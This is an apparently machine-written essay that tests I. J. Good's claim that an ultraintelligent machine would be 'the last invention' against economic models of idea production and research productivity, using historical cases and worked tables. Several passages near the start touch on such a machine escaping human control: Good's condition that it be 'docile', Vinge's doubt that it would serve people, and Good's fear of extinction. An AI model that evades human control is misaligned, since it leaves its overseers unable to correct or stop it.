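# Could one machine end the need for invention? The economics of ideas and their exhaustion

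## The claim that one machine could be the last invention

The "last invention" is a name for an artificial intelligence so capable that people would never need to invent anything again. The argument for it comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician. He worked on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and talked there with Alan Turing about machines that might think. Good reasoned that designing machines is a kind of thinking, so a machine that thought better than any person would also design better machines than any person could. Those machines would in turn design others.

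Economists regard new ideas as the main source of lasting growth in living standards, and they study how much research it takes to produce them. Many find that each gain takes more research than the one before. If they are right, a machine that took over research would face the same rising difficulty as the people it replaced, and its effect on living standards would depend on whether it improved faster than research got harder.

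### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most of the paper concerns neurons, memory and meaning, and the argument about invention is a single paragraph near the start. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good left a step unstated, which is that people managed to design the first machine and it is a better designer than they are. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

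Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises support the conclusion that a better machine is possible, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long the next one would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is much more than a fifth better than the first. An explosion requires the improvements to hold their size or come faster, and Good gives no reason why they should. Economists have since written his loop as an equation, in which whether an explosion occurs depends on quantities that can be measured.

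Good had made the argument before, with more detail about what the machines would do. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that people would set to work designing an even better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" while human scientists played a lesser role. A note to that essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. That is a strong claim about speed, but much weaker than the claim of unlimited growth that some later writers have in mind.

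The 1962 essay also contains the first doubts. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. An editor of the book added a bracketed comment that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor also suggested that human scientists might have clues from experience that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, has dated badly, but the general point holds up and is close to what economists now argue about.

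Good's forecasts of the date were poor. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and he later called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, according to a quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. These errors don't affect whether his argument is valid, because it concerns what would follow from such a machine, not when someone will build one.

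People who quote the 1965 paragraph often leave out the end of the sentence about the last invention, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ends its quotation just before this condition. Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers almost always omit the condition, along with the 1965 paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

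The condition matters because a machine that was not docile would leave people with at least one thing to invent, a way of controlling it, and they would have to invent it without the machine's help. Good's wording is also somewhat circular. He expects the machine to tell people how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it were already fairly well disposed towards them. In 1959 Good had thought that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his essay on the point at which such machines overtake people, but was not reassured by it. He objects that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

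Good was also uncertain whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit or harm the world. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, although "the sign is uncertain". By 1998 he was more pessimistic. Barrat found a biographical note from that year in which Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

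### A recent version and a recent dissent

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has summed up the hope behind Good's argument as "solving intelligence" in order to "solve everything else". This goes further than Good, who wrote that people would no longer need to invent. "Everything else" includes problems that no invention is sure to solve, such as a dispute over who should pay for a water supply.

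Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, quotes the slogan to dispute it. His essay, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, appeared in several newspapers in March 2026, including Taipei Times (2026) and Arab News. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can perform any cognitive task. Frey grants for the sake of argument that future systems will learn, experiment and find novel solutions, but he still rejects the conclusion for three reasons.

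His first objection is that an idea becomes useful only if every step between discovery and use succeeds. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines but broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, an AGI might greatly speed up the early stages of medical research and still improve nobody's life if it could not get a drug through clinical trials, manufacture it at scale and secure approval. This objection doesn't contradict Good's definition, because it concerns work that is only partly intellectual. But it is a strong objection to the expectation that a rapid increase in inventions would quickly bring a similar increase in benefits.

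Frey then argues that an AGI would have to outperform people who are using AGI, which is harder than outperforming people alone. His evidence comes from the board game Go, in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In 2023 researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. So a system can be far ahead of people on average and still have blind spots that a person can make up for. Good could reply that a machine with such blind spots does not yet far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and so is not ultraintelligent. That reply saves his argument, but it makes the machine harder to build. The Go case is also limited evidence about research, because a scientist studying a disease does not face an opponent trying to exploit their weaknesses.

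Frey's last reason is that much useful knowledge exists only in practice. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories to learn the sequencing, tooling and daily problem-solving on the shop floor, which no blueprint contained. Sensors in workplaces might capture some of this, but Frey expects workers to hold things back and European privacy law to forbid much of the recording. His examples show that such knowledge is hard to copy from other people. A machine that could run its own experiments in its own factory might not need to copy it, but would then have to spend the time that Ford's workers spent learning it.

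### What the claim requires

Good asserts only an end to human inventing, not an end to inventing altogether. He expected inventing to speed up, and wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. Inventing would end altogether only if useful ideas ran out or people stopped wanting anything new, and Good argues for neither. Readers easily confuse the two conclusions. Barrat, paraphrasing Good, writes that after the explosion machines would meet all of man's needs, which goes well beyond Good's original sentence.

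For the last invention to bring the prosperity that its advocates expect, four things have to be true:

1. Invention is what limits prosperity.
2. A machine could do every part of inventing.
3. The machine's progress would outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Its inventions would take effect without other limits holding them back.

Good's own conclusion requires much less than this. If a machine is better than people at every part of inventing, and there are enough such machines, then people need not invent, even if there is no explosion and the machines' discoveries come slowly and change little. But the supply of machines must be sufficient. Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive, and the owners of a scarce machine would use it on the most valuable problems and leave the rest to people, who would go on inventing even though the machine could do it better.

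The larger promise needs all four, and any one can fail while the others hold. Engineers worked out how to make water safe to drink long ago, yet many people still lack safe water. To the extent that poverty is like this, a better inventor would not relieve it. Inventing includes building prototypes and running tests as well as thinking, so a machine could meet Good's definition and still need people to do the physical work. The editor in 1962 doubted whether any intelligence, however great, could keep ahead of difficulty. Frey's drug that never reaches a patient fails at the final stage, after the inventing has gone well. Good's condition about docility is separate from the four because it concerns whether the machine would work for people at all.

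### The economist's terms

Economists define an *idea* as a recipe or design that any number of people can use at once without using it up, and they call such things *nonrival*. A baker cannot use an oven that another baker is using, but a million bakers can follow the same bread recipe on the same morning. A single inventor, human or mechanical, can therefore matter to the whole world, because the cost of finding an idea is paid only once while the benefit grows with the number of users. Nonrival ideas are not always free to use, since a patent or secrecy can stop people from using them.

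*Total factor productivity* is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a bakery rearranges its work and makes 1,100 loaves a day instead of 1,000 with the same ten workers and four ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 10%. Economists usually measure an economy's stock of useful ideas by its total factor productivity. The measure is indirect, because it also reflects anything else that changes output from given inputs, such as bad weather on farms.

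*Research effort* is the effective quantity of research done in a year, whether people or machines do it. If a laboratory of 100 scientists acquires a program that does the work of 50 more, its research effort rises from 100 to 150. *Research productivity* is the growth rate of productivity divided by research effort. If 100 researchers raise productivity by 2% a year, research productivity is 0.02 percentage points per researcher.

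An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. A laboratory that takes on 10% more staff and makes 5% more discoveries has an elasticity of discoveries to staff of about 0.5. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Tea and coffee substitute for each other fairly well at breakfast, but bicycle frames and wheels hardly do at all. A workshop with a thousand wheels and one frame can make only one bicycle. Frey's claim about weak links is that the stages of innovation are more like frames and wheels than like tea and coffee.

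It follows from the definition of research productivity that

growth rate of productivity = research effort × research productivity.

The numbers below are invented and show how the two terms can pull against each other.

| Situation | Research effort (researchers or their equivalent) | Research productivity (percentage points per researcher) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
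| Twice the researchers, ideas twice as hard to find | 200 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Machines add the equivalent of 1,800 researchers, ideas get no harder | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20% |
| The same machines, ideas ten times as hard to find | 2,000 | 0.001 | 2% |

The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it splits a vague question into two measurable ones: how much research a machine would add, and how the yield of each unit of research would change meanwhile. In the last row of the table, machines have multiplied research tenfold and growth is back at its starting rate.

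Research productivity can fall even when researchers are as able as ever and discover just as much, because growth is measured as a proportion. If productivity stands at 100 and researchers add 2 units in a year, it grows by 2%. Once it reaches 200, the same researchers adding the same 2 units produce growth of only 1%, so their research productivity has halved. Nor does the decline mean that ideas are running out, since exhaustion in the strict sense would require research productivity of zero, where no amount of effort yields any growth. Above zero, growth can continue if research effort rises fast enough to offset the decline, and a machine that does research might raise effort far faster than any country can train scientists.

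## Earlier predictions that invention would run out

Predictions that invention would end, or at least run short, are older than computers. Since 1930 economists have feared shortages of improvements to particular industries, new industries large enough to keep people in work, able inventors, and important inventions in general. Several of these shortages never occurred, though not all for the same reason, and some of the arguments behind the failed forecasts are still used.

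### The remark about the Patent Office

Nobody seems to have made the most famous prediction of this kind, that "everything that can be invented has been invented". It is attributed to Charles Duell, who ran the United States Patent Office at the end of the nineteenth century and supposedly proposed closing it for that reason. Duell told Congress in 1899 that the country's economic future depended on innovation, according to Conversable Economist's *Technological Pessimism and Too Good to Check Quotations* (2012). The words did appear in print that year, but as a joke in the comic magazine Punch. IP Mall points out that patents had risen by about 3,000 in a single year, which makes it hard to believe that Duell expected them to stop. It also reports that *The Experts Speak*, a popular book, printed the remark as part of Duell's 1899 report to the president and cited another popular book,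 from 1981, as its source.

In an older version of the story, a patent official resigns because he has nothing left to do. Eber Jeffery looked for such an official in 1940 and found none, according to Faktoider's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. Jeffery thought the story might have grown out of an 1843 report by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that the yearly progress of invention strained belief and seemed to herald a time when human improvement must end. That reads more like amazement at the pace of invention than a forecast. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, says many researchers have examined the tale and none has found significant evidence for it, whether about Duell or Ellsworth.

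Other people may have made the prediction in earnest. Machlup (1962), in *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions*, wrote that recognised authorities had repeatedly announced over the previous hundred years that all the important inventions had been made, and that people listened to them more during depressions. He found their predictions comical, since cars, electricity, radio and nuclear power came afterwards. But he named none of these authorities, so it is hard to know how many there were or exactly what they claimed.

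### When a single industry slows

The economist Simon Kuznets made a narrower claim with much better evidence. In *Secular movement in production and prices* (1930), he studied long records of output and found that industries tend to grow more slowly as they age. He attributed this partly to inventors improving an industry's main operations first, which leaves less for later inventors to improve. Burns (1934), in *The Growth of Total Production*, likewise found that American industries since the Civil War had grown at very different rates but had generally slowed with age.

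The whole economy doesn't have to slow down when individual industries do. In *Cycles in the Growth of Industries*, another chapter of the same book, Burns even treated the slowing of industries as a sign of how progressive the American economy was. Suppose that a third of output comes from a young industry growing at 8% a year, a third from a middle-aged one growing at 4%, and a third from an old one that has stopped growing. Total output grows at 4%. A generation later all three have slowed, but the total can still grow at 4% if enough young industries have appeared.

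Slower growth also doesn't show that an industry has run out of ideas, because it might have run out of customers. Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, tried to distinguish the two causes in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) by comparing American patents with investment in railways, farming, paper making and oil refining. If inventors run out of ideas first, patents should fall before investment does, because firms will have fewer new machines worth buying. If customers disappear first, patents should fall at the same time as investment or later.

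Schmookler's best data were on railways, where share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Over about a century of swings, patents usually turned one to three years after investment. Since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, he concluded only that the two had moved together. He then used a list of about 250 important inventions to check whether these had come first. Even when he dated the swings in the way most favourable to that idea, important inventions led investment at only three of the seven low points and three of the seven high points. He attributed the long decline to road transport, which had taken the railways' business, so inventors and investors went elsewhere.

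Oil refining is a more striking case. Invention levelled off around 1870, when the industry mainly made kerosene for lamps, and rose sharply again in the early 1900s, when cars created a demand for petrol. Someone looking at the patents in 1895 could easily have concluded that there was nothing left to invent in refining. Farming fits the pattern less well, because patents for farm machinery drifted down after about 1915 while investment in machinery generally rose, as would happen if ideas were running out. But Schmookler counted only mechanical inventions and left out advances such as hybrid corn, so inventors may have moved from machinery to plant breeding.

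Schmookler developed the argument at book length in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Scherer later repeated his comparison across industries in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, using patents from 443 American corporations, and found a weaker but substantial link between an industry's investment and the number of inventions for its use. These findings are good evidence that invention in an industry can dwindle while ideas remain, but weaker evidence that ideas never run short, because patent counts don't show whether each patent is worth less than the last or took more work.

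### Hansen and the next great industry

If every industry slows with age, an economy needs new ones to replace them. Alvin Hansen of Harvard doubted that they would arrive in time. He gave his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, when many people were still out of work after a weak recovery from the Depression. In the address, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939), he argued that full employment requires a lot of investment, which had come from three sources: population growth, new territory and new technology.

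Two of these were nearly gone. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s, but was growing by only half as much in the 1930s, and forecasters expected a further fall. Hansen estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60% of American investment in the late nineteenth century. There was also no important land left to settle. That left technology. Hansen thought it advanced in leaps, through new industries as large as railways or cars, and that when such an industry stopped growing, the economy would stagnate until another of similar size appeared. He saw none in the 1930s.

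Hansen feared a shortage of profitable things to invest in, and therefore of jobs. People sometimes remember this as a prediction that invention was over, but he said there was no basis for thinking new industries a thing of the past, and he wanted technology to advance faster. O'Rourke said in a British Academy lecture that Hansen's "secular stagnation" was about too little spending, whereas some later writers have used the phrase for slower technological progress.

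The population forecast was badly wrong. Birth rates recovered by the Second World War, and the baby boom followed, along with new suburbs and far more cars. The rest of Hansen's argument is harder to judge, because he expected stagnation only if governments did nothing about it, and the American government spent enormous sums on the war and then on defence. George Terborgh attacked the theory in a 1945 book. According to Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh’s The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014), he argued that population growth was a poor predictor of spurts in economic growth. He also found no evidence that investment in major innovations had grown faster than investment in minor ones. If he was right about that, an economy might do well on many small improvements in the periods between major innovations like the railway.

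### Whether invention as a whole gets harder

In 1962 Machlup divided writers on the subject into two schools. One held that invention speeds up because each new idea can combine with all the existing ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. The other held that invention slows down because technology has limits and each invention leaves less to invent. Machlup thought neither school had proved its case. Logic does not require the possibilities to be either narrow or endless, and people had observed invention speeding up or slowing down over periods too short to settle the question.

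Machlup's own contribution was to ask how an invention changes the list of problems worth working on. Some inventions shorten the list by solving a problem, while others add to it, as a new kind of engine does when it creates work for people who design its fuels, gears and cooling systems. He suggested that writers who predicted a slowdown had mostly been thinking of particular industries, where inventions tend to shorten the list, while those who predicted acceleration were thinking of technology as a whole, where inventions probably lengthen it. Both could be right, since railway engineers can run short of useful improvements while aircraft designers have more than they can handle.

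But Machlup also saw that a longer list of problems does not guarantee faster progress. The new problems may be harder than the old ones, so invention could slow down even though there is more left to invent than ever. This possibility seriously weakens the argument that fears of exhaustion are misplaced because so much has yet to be invented.

There were already signs that inventions were taking more hours of work. Machlup warned that the cause might be too many researchers working on the same problems at once, rather than inventions becoming harder. If a country doubles its researchers overnight, they face the same list of problems with the same knowledge, and more of them will arrive at the same answers. This duplication can disappear as the list grows, whereas rising difficulty would remain.

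Machlup also worried about the supply of inventors. When a country spends more on invention, it must raise pay to attract people, the newcomers may be less able, their work may overlap with other people's, and firms will leave a larger share of the results unused. He gave no figures, but these four losses multiply. If each one reduces a 10% increase to 8%, then 10% more spending yields about 4% more inventions in use (10% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A machine that its owners could copy cheaply would largely remove the losses from pay and ability, but not the other two, because copies can duplicate one another's work just as people do.

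The fear of exhaustion came back in the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed across much of the world. The number of patents granted in the United States peaked around 1970 and then fell for most of the decade, and most other countries, though not Japan, had similar trends. In *Patents* (1989), the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches called the exhaustion of inventive opportunities "a major suspect" in the slowdown, but he then showed that the fall in American patents was misleading. The Patent Office had granted fewer patents because it was short of money, so the figures reflected its budget more than the number of inventions.

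That did not explain why patents had grown more slowly than research spending for decades. Some economists found that inventions per scientist had fallen in many countries, and took this as evidence that the potential for invention was running out. They argued that neither the standards for granting patents nor firms' patenting habits had changed enough to explain the fall. Griliches disagreed, and in a survey published the following year he again attributed the trend to a change in what a patent means, not to diminishing returns. This is possible, because if firms go from patenting half of their inventions to patenting a third, patents per researcher fall by a third even though researchers invent as much as before. However, his 1989 paper offered this explanation only as a conjecture, and it is much less certain than his finding about the Patent Office's budget. Later economists have avoided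 the problem by measuring results such as crop yields instead of patents, and many still find that research productivity has fallen.

### Inventions that can happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has made the best-known recent case for a slowdown. His 2012 working paper reminded Conversable Economist of the Duell story, but Gordon argues that the inventions of roughly 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in ways that cannot happen again, not that people have invented everything. Electric light, running water, indoor toilets and motor vehicles replaced candles, carried water, outhouses and horses, and a household can make each of those changes only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly become faster since.

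Gordon cites statistics showing that American productivity grew much faster in the middle decades of the twentieth century than it has since about 1970. Computers and the internet revived growth from the mid-1990s, but only for about a decade. He infers that digital technology has affected a smaller part of life than the earlier inventions did.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, replies that Gordon is looking at past inventions and overlooking the tools that scientists use to make new ones. Better microscopes helped nineteenth-century scientists establish that germs cause disease, which led to cleaner water and new vaccines. Nobody could have predicted those gains by studying the technology of 1800. Mokyr thinks that fast computers and machines that read DNA are doing something similar now by letting researchers investigate questions they previously couldn't.

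Gordon is clearly right that some gains cannot repeat. Once every house has running water, further improvements to plumbing add little, as in Kuznets's aging industries. But this shows only that particular lines of technology run out, and Gordon's argument also requires new lines to be less valuable than the old ones. His productivity figures support that claim for the last half-century but cannot establish it for the next. Mokyr gives a good reason to expect new lines, but not to expect that they will be as valuable as electricity or inexpensive to open. Even with much better instruments, scientists may need far more people and money for each advance if the problems those instruments reveal are hard enough.

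## How economists model the production of ideas

Gordon and Mokyr disagree about how much future research will add to productivity. Economists study that question with an equation they call the *idea production function*, which relates a year's new ideas to the research effort behind them and to the ideas people already have:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is total factor productivity, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort. The constant δ (delta) reflects how well a country turns research into productivity, which might depend on factors such as the quality of its universities. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) correspond, respectively, to two worries that Machlup raised in 1962, that researchers may repeat one another's work and that new problems may be harder than old ones.

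### Duplication and rising difficulty

If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the number of discoveries. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double them, because many of the extra researchers arrive at the same results.

The equation treats research effort as a single number, which assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from this equation to model AI research but objects to that assumption. It implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, a million copies of a mediocre research program may add much less to R than a million times what one copy adds.

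β measures rising difficulty. It is a net figure, because existing ideas also help researchers to find new ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ R^λ / A^β

The table shows what happens when productivity doubles and research effort stays the same.

| β | Amount added to productivity each year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | doubles | unchanged |
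| 0.2 | rises by 74% | falls by 13% |
| 1 | unchanged | halves |
| 3.1 | falls by 77% | falls by 88% |

Researchers can therefore achieve more each year even when β is positive. At a β of 0.2, they achieve considerably more than before, but less than the doubling needed to keep growth steady. Many papers write φ (phi) in place of 1 − β, so a φ of 1 is the same as a β of zero.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

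The modern literature starts with Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which uses a version of the equation in which λ is 1 and β is zero. In the paper, A is the number of designs for new machines. A design's owner can make and sell the machine, and a patent can stop anyone else from doing so. But other inventors can study the design for free and use what they learn to design something different. An engineer today is therefore more productive than an equally well-trained engineer a century ago, and Romer assumed that this productivity grows in exact proportion to the number of existing designs.

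When β is zero, A drops out of the growth equation and growth depends only on how much research people do. If a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, two million would produce 4% a year indefinitely. After fifty years, productivity would be 7.1 times its starting level instead of 2.7 times.

Romer acknowledged that this choice made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly because it simplified the algebra, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. Griliches and others were already debating whether the fall in patents per scientist was evidence of such a decline. Romer accepted that theory could not settle the matter. If research did become less rewarding, he expected skilled people to leave it for manufacturing and growth to slow.

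Romer also kept the number of skilled people fixed, so he did not test his model against a rising number of researchers. Charles Jones of Stanford University did so a few years later in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He noted that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million about four decades later. In Japan the number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, an American economy growing at 2% in 1950 would have been growing at around 10% four decades later. But productivity growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

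These figures are hard to reconcile with Romer's version. Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen strongly in all four countries, so combining them to allow for countries using each other's ideas doesn't change the result. Some other factor could have been holding growth back, but it would have had to worsen at the same pace as research expanded for decades, and nobody has a good candidate. Some of the rise may reflect firms that began to count engineers who had always done research, though this would have to explain nearly all of a fivefold increase for the model to fit.

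### Steady growth when ideas get harder to find

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) keeps most of Romer's model but changes the exponent, setting β above zero. Research effort can then rise for decades while the growth rate stays flat.

The rate of steady growth follows from the equation for the growth rate, δ R^λ / A^β. This fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of productivity. Setting the two equal gives

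steady growth of productivity = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β.

If λ is 1, β is 3.1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 1.29% a year in the long run. If productivity starts out growing at a different rate, its growth rate moves towards 1.29%. When productivity grows faster than that, the bottom of the fraction rises faster than the top, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, the reverse happens.

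Economists call such models *semi-endogenous*. Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort can keep growing, and ultimately on population growth. Suppose a government permanently doubles the share of people who work in research. Productivity growth speeds up at first, but once the share settles at its new level, research effort grows no faster than before, so productivity growth falls back to its old rate. The country remains richer than it would otherwise have been, which is called a *level effect*. In Romer's model, the same change would produce a *growth effect*, a lasting rise in the growth rate itself.

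Jones found something like a level effect in data on investment in machinery and buildings, rather than research. When a rich country permanently raised the share of income it invested by one percentage point, growth increased for about six years and output per person ended up roughly 1% higher.

### More researchers, more products

Alwyn Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) explained Jones's evidence while keeping Romer's assumption that β is zero. Young borrowed the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who had studied inventions in merchant shipping. Gilfillan noticed in the 1930s that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many different ways. James Watt was proud of the mechanism that guided the piston rod in his steam engine, but Gilfillan found twenty ways of doing the same thing in a book from 1901. Another book described eighteen radically different methods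 of contraception.

A bigger market makes it profitable to develop more of these alternatives, and each needs its own researchers to keep improving. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on ten products and improve each by 2% a year. If the economy grows until 5,000 researchers are working on fifty products, each product still has 100 researchers and improves by 2% a year. Consumers benefit from the wider choice, but this is a level effect. In the equation, growth depends on research effort divided by the number of products, so research can expand along with the economy without speeding up growth.

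In Young's model, a general subsidy to innovation leads firms to launch more products but leaves long-run growth unchanged. Howitt (1999), in *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, built a related model in which research subsidies permanently raise growth, so it keeps the growth effect that Jones's model removes.

If a machine did ten times as much research while the number of customers stayed the same, the effect on growth would depend on what determines the number of products. If it is the number of customers, each product would have ten times as many researchers, and growth would rise permanently. But if the lower cost of research led firms to launch ten times as many products, the rate of improvement would return to its original level. In the past, firms launched more products while the numbers of researchers and customers were both growing, so history is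 a poor guide to which would happen.

Jones's main criticism was that this explanation works only if the number of products grows exactly as fast as the population. He showed in *Growth* (Jones, 1998) that if products grow in number more slowly than people, research per product keeps rising and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If they grow faster, research per product falls, and lasting growth again depends on population. The explanation also requires β to be exactly zero, whereas Jones's model works for any β above zero. This is a reason to doubt Young's result but not to dismiss it, because a theory that requires an exact value can still be a good approximation if the true value is close.

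### Evidence for and against the two explanations

If research effort grows more slowly, productivity growth should eventually slow as well in Jones's model, but in Howitt's it should hold steady as long as the economy devotes the same share of its resources to research.

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared these predictions with American data. The growth rate of the research workforce had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1953, but productivity growth had not fallen dramatically. Spending on research had stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of national income every year from 1957 to 2000. They also found that the semi-endogenous model kept forecasting a slowdown that did not happen. Howitt was testing his own theory against a rival's, but he and Ha conceded that, although his theory forecast productivity better, it fitted the past path little better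 than Jones's.

These results fit Jones's model poorly, though less so if β is small. With β at 3.1 and steady growth of 1.29%, a modest gap between actual and steady growth halves in about 17 years, so a fall in the growth of research effort should have shown up well before 2000. With β at 0.2, halving the gap takes about 270 years, and the effect would barely show in half a century of data. But with β that low, growth should not have stayed flat. It should have more than quadrupled if the number of researchers rose fivefold while productivity doubled.

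Two other facts weaken the case for Howitt's model. First, his result depends on how one measures the share of resources that goes to research. Spending was steady as a share of income, but Jones (2002) reported that the share of American workers in research and development had tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three-quarters of 1%. If growth depends on the share of workers, growth should have risen. Second, the data end in 2000, in the middle of the short productivity revival that Gordon describes. A semi-endogenous model would predict the slowdown that followed, although it may have had other causes.

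More recently, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) tested a larger set of countries in *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*. They found no link between the amount of research a country does and its growth rate in 19 rich countries, but a significant one in 26 emerging economies. Their explanation, which agrees with the semi-endogenous model, is that extra research raises growth for a time in emerging economies because they are still approaching their long-run path. I would be cautious about the finding for emerging economies.

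When the two authors left out China and India, the link with the number of researchers was no longer distinguishable from zero, and only the link with research spending on equipment and other capital remained. Researchers in emerging economies also spend much of their time adapting foreign technology, work that may not get harder the way new discoveries do.

The most direct test is to follow a single product. If Young is right, research only appears less productive because it is spread over more products, so a fixed number of researchers should be able to improve any one product at a steady rate indefinitely. If β is above zero, keeping up that rate should take more and more researchers. Studies of crop yields and similar measures mostly find that more researchers are needed, which suggests that the growing number of products explains at most part of the apparent fall in research productivity.

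### A tenfold jump in research

Suppose λ is 1 and research effort jumps tenfold overnight, then grows at its old rate. The cause could be a machine or an influx of trained scientists, since both enter the equation the same way.

Growth immediately becomes ten times faster. But if β is above zero, the faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so growth starts to fall. It returns to its old rate once A^β is ten times what it would otherwise have been. With β at 3.1, this happens when productivity is 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times what it would have been. With β at 0.2, it happens at 10^(1/0.2), or 100,000, times. With β at zero, growth stays ten times faster permanently.

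The next table shows three economies that were all growing by 1.29% a year before the jump. That rate was steady only if research effort was growing by 4% a year in the first, by about 0.26% in the second and not at all in the third. "Multiple" means productivity divided by what it would have been without the jump.

| Years after the jump | β = 3.1: growth | Multiple | β = 0.2: growth | Multiple | β = 0: growth | Multiple |
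|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1 | 12.9% | 1 | 12.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 | 10.5% | 2.8 | 12.9% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 6.2% | 40 | 12.9% | 330 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 2.1 | 4.2% | 260 | 12.9% | 110,000 |
| Eventually | 1.3% | 2.1 | 1.3% | 100,000 | 12.9% | no limit |

With β at 3.1, most of the extra growth comes in the first decade or two. People would notice a boom, then a return to normal growth in a country about twice as rich. With β at 0.2, the gain is still only a level effect, but it takes about 750 years to reach half its full size, so anyone alive at the time would find it hard to distinguish from a permanent rise in growth. In practice, whether β is exactly zero matters much less than whether it is large or small.

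The effect is limited because research effort growing at 4% a year would have increased tenfold anyway in about 58 years. The jump therefore eventually puts the first economy about 58 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and that lead never grows. Duplication shrinks the gain further, because the final multiple is generally 10^(λ/β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 3.1, the multiple is only about 1.45.

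A breakthrough that supplied ideas without a lasting increase in research would achieve even less. Suppose a machine doubled productivity overnight and then broke down. With β at 3.1, new ideas would be much harder for the remaining researchers to find, and growth would drop from 1.29% to about 0.15% a year. A century later, productivity would be only about 4% higher than if the machine had never existed, because without it, people would have made most of the same discoveries by then. This assumes the machine finds the same ideas people would have found, only sooner. If it found ideas that people could never have reached, more of the gain would last.

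### If research effort stops growing

The calculations so far assume that research effort resumes its old growth after the jump. If it stops growing instead and β is above zero, productivity keeps rising, but its growth rate keeps falling. Tadepalli rewrites the equation to show that A^β rises in line with the total amount of research ever done, after allowing for duplication. Constant research effort adds the same amount to this total each year, so the total grows by a smaller percentage each year.

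If research effort stopped growing in an economy with β at 3.1 and initial productivity growth of 1.29% a year, growth would halve within 25 years and fall to about 0.26% within a century. Productivity would by then be 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times if research effort had kept growing by 4% a year. With β at 1, productivity would rise by the same amount every year, which Groth (2016) calls arithmetic growth in *Robustness issues and scale effects*. Young complained that Jones had removed the influence of an economy's size on growth only by "purging all long-run growth from the model". That is too strong if population is growing, but it fairly describes what happens when research effort is constant.

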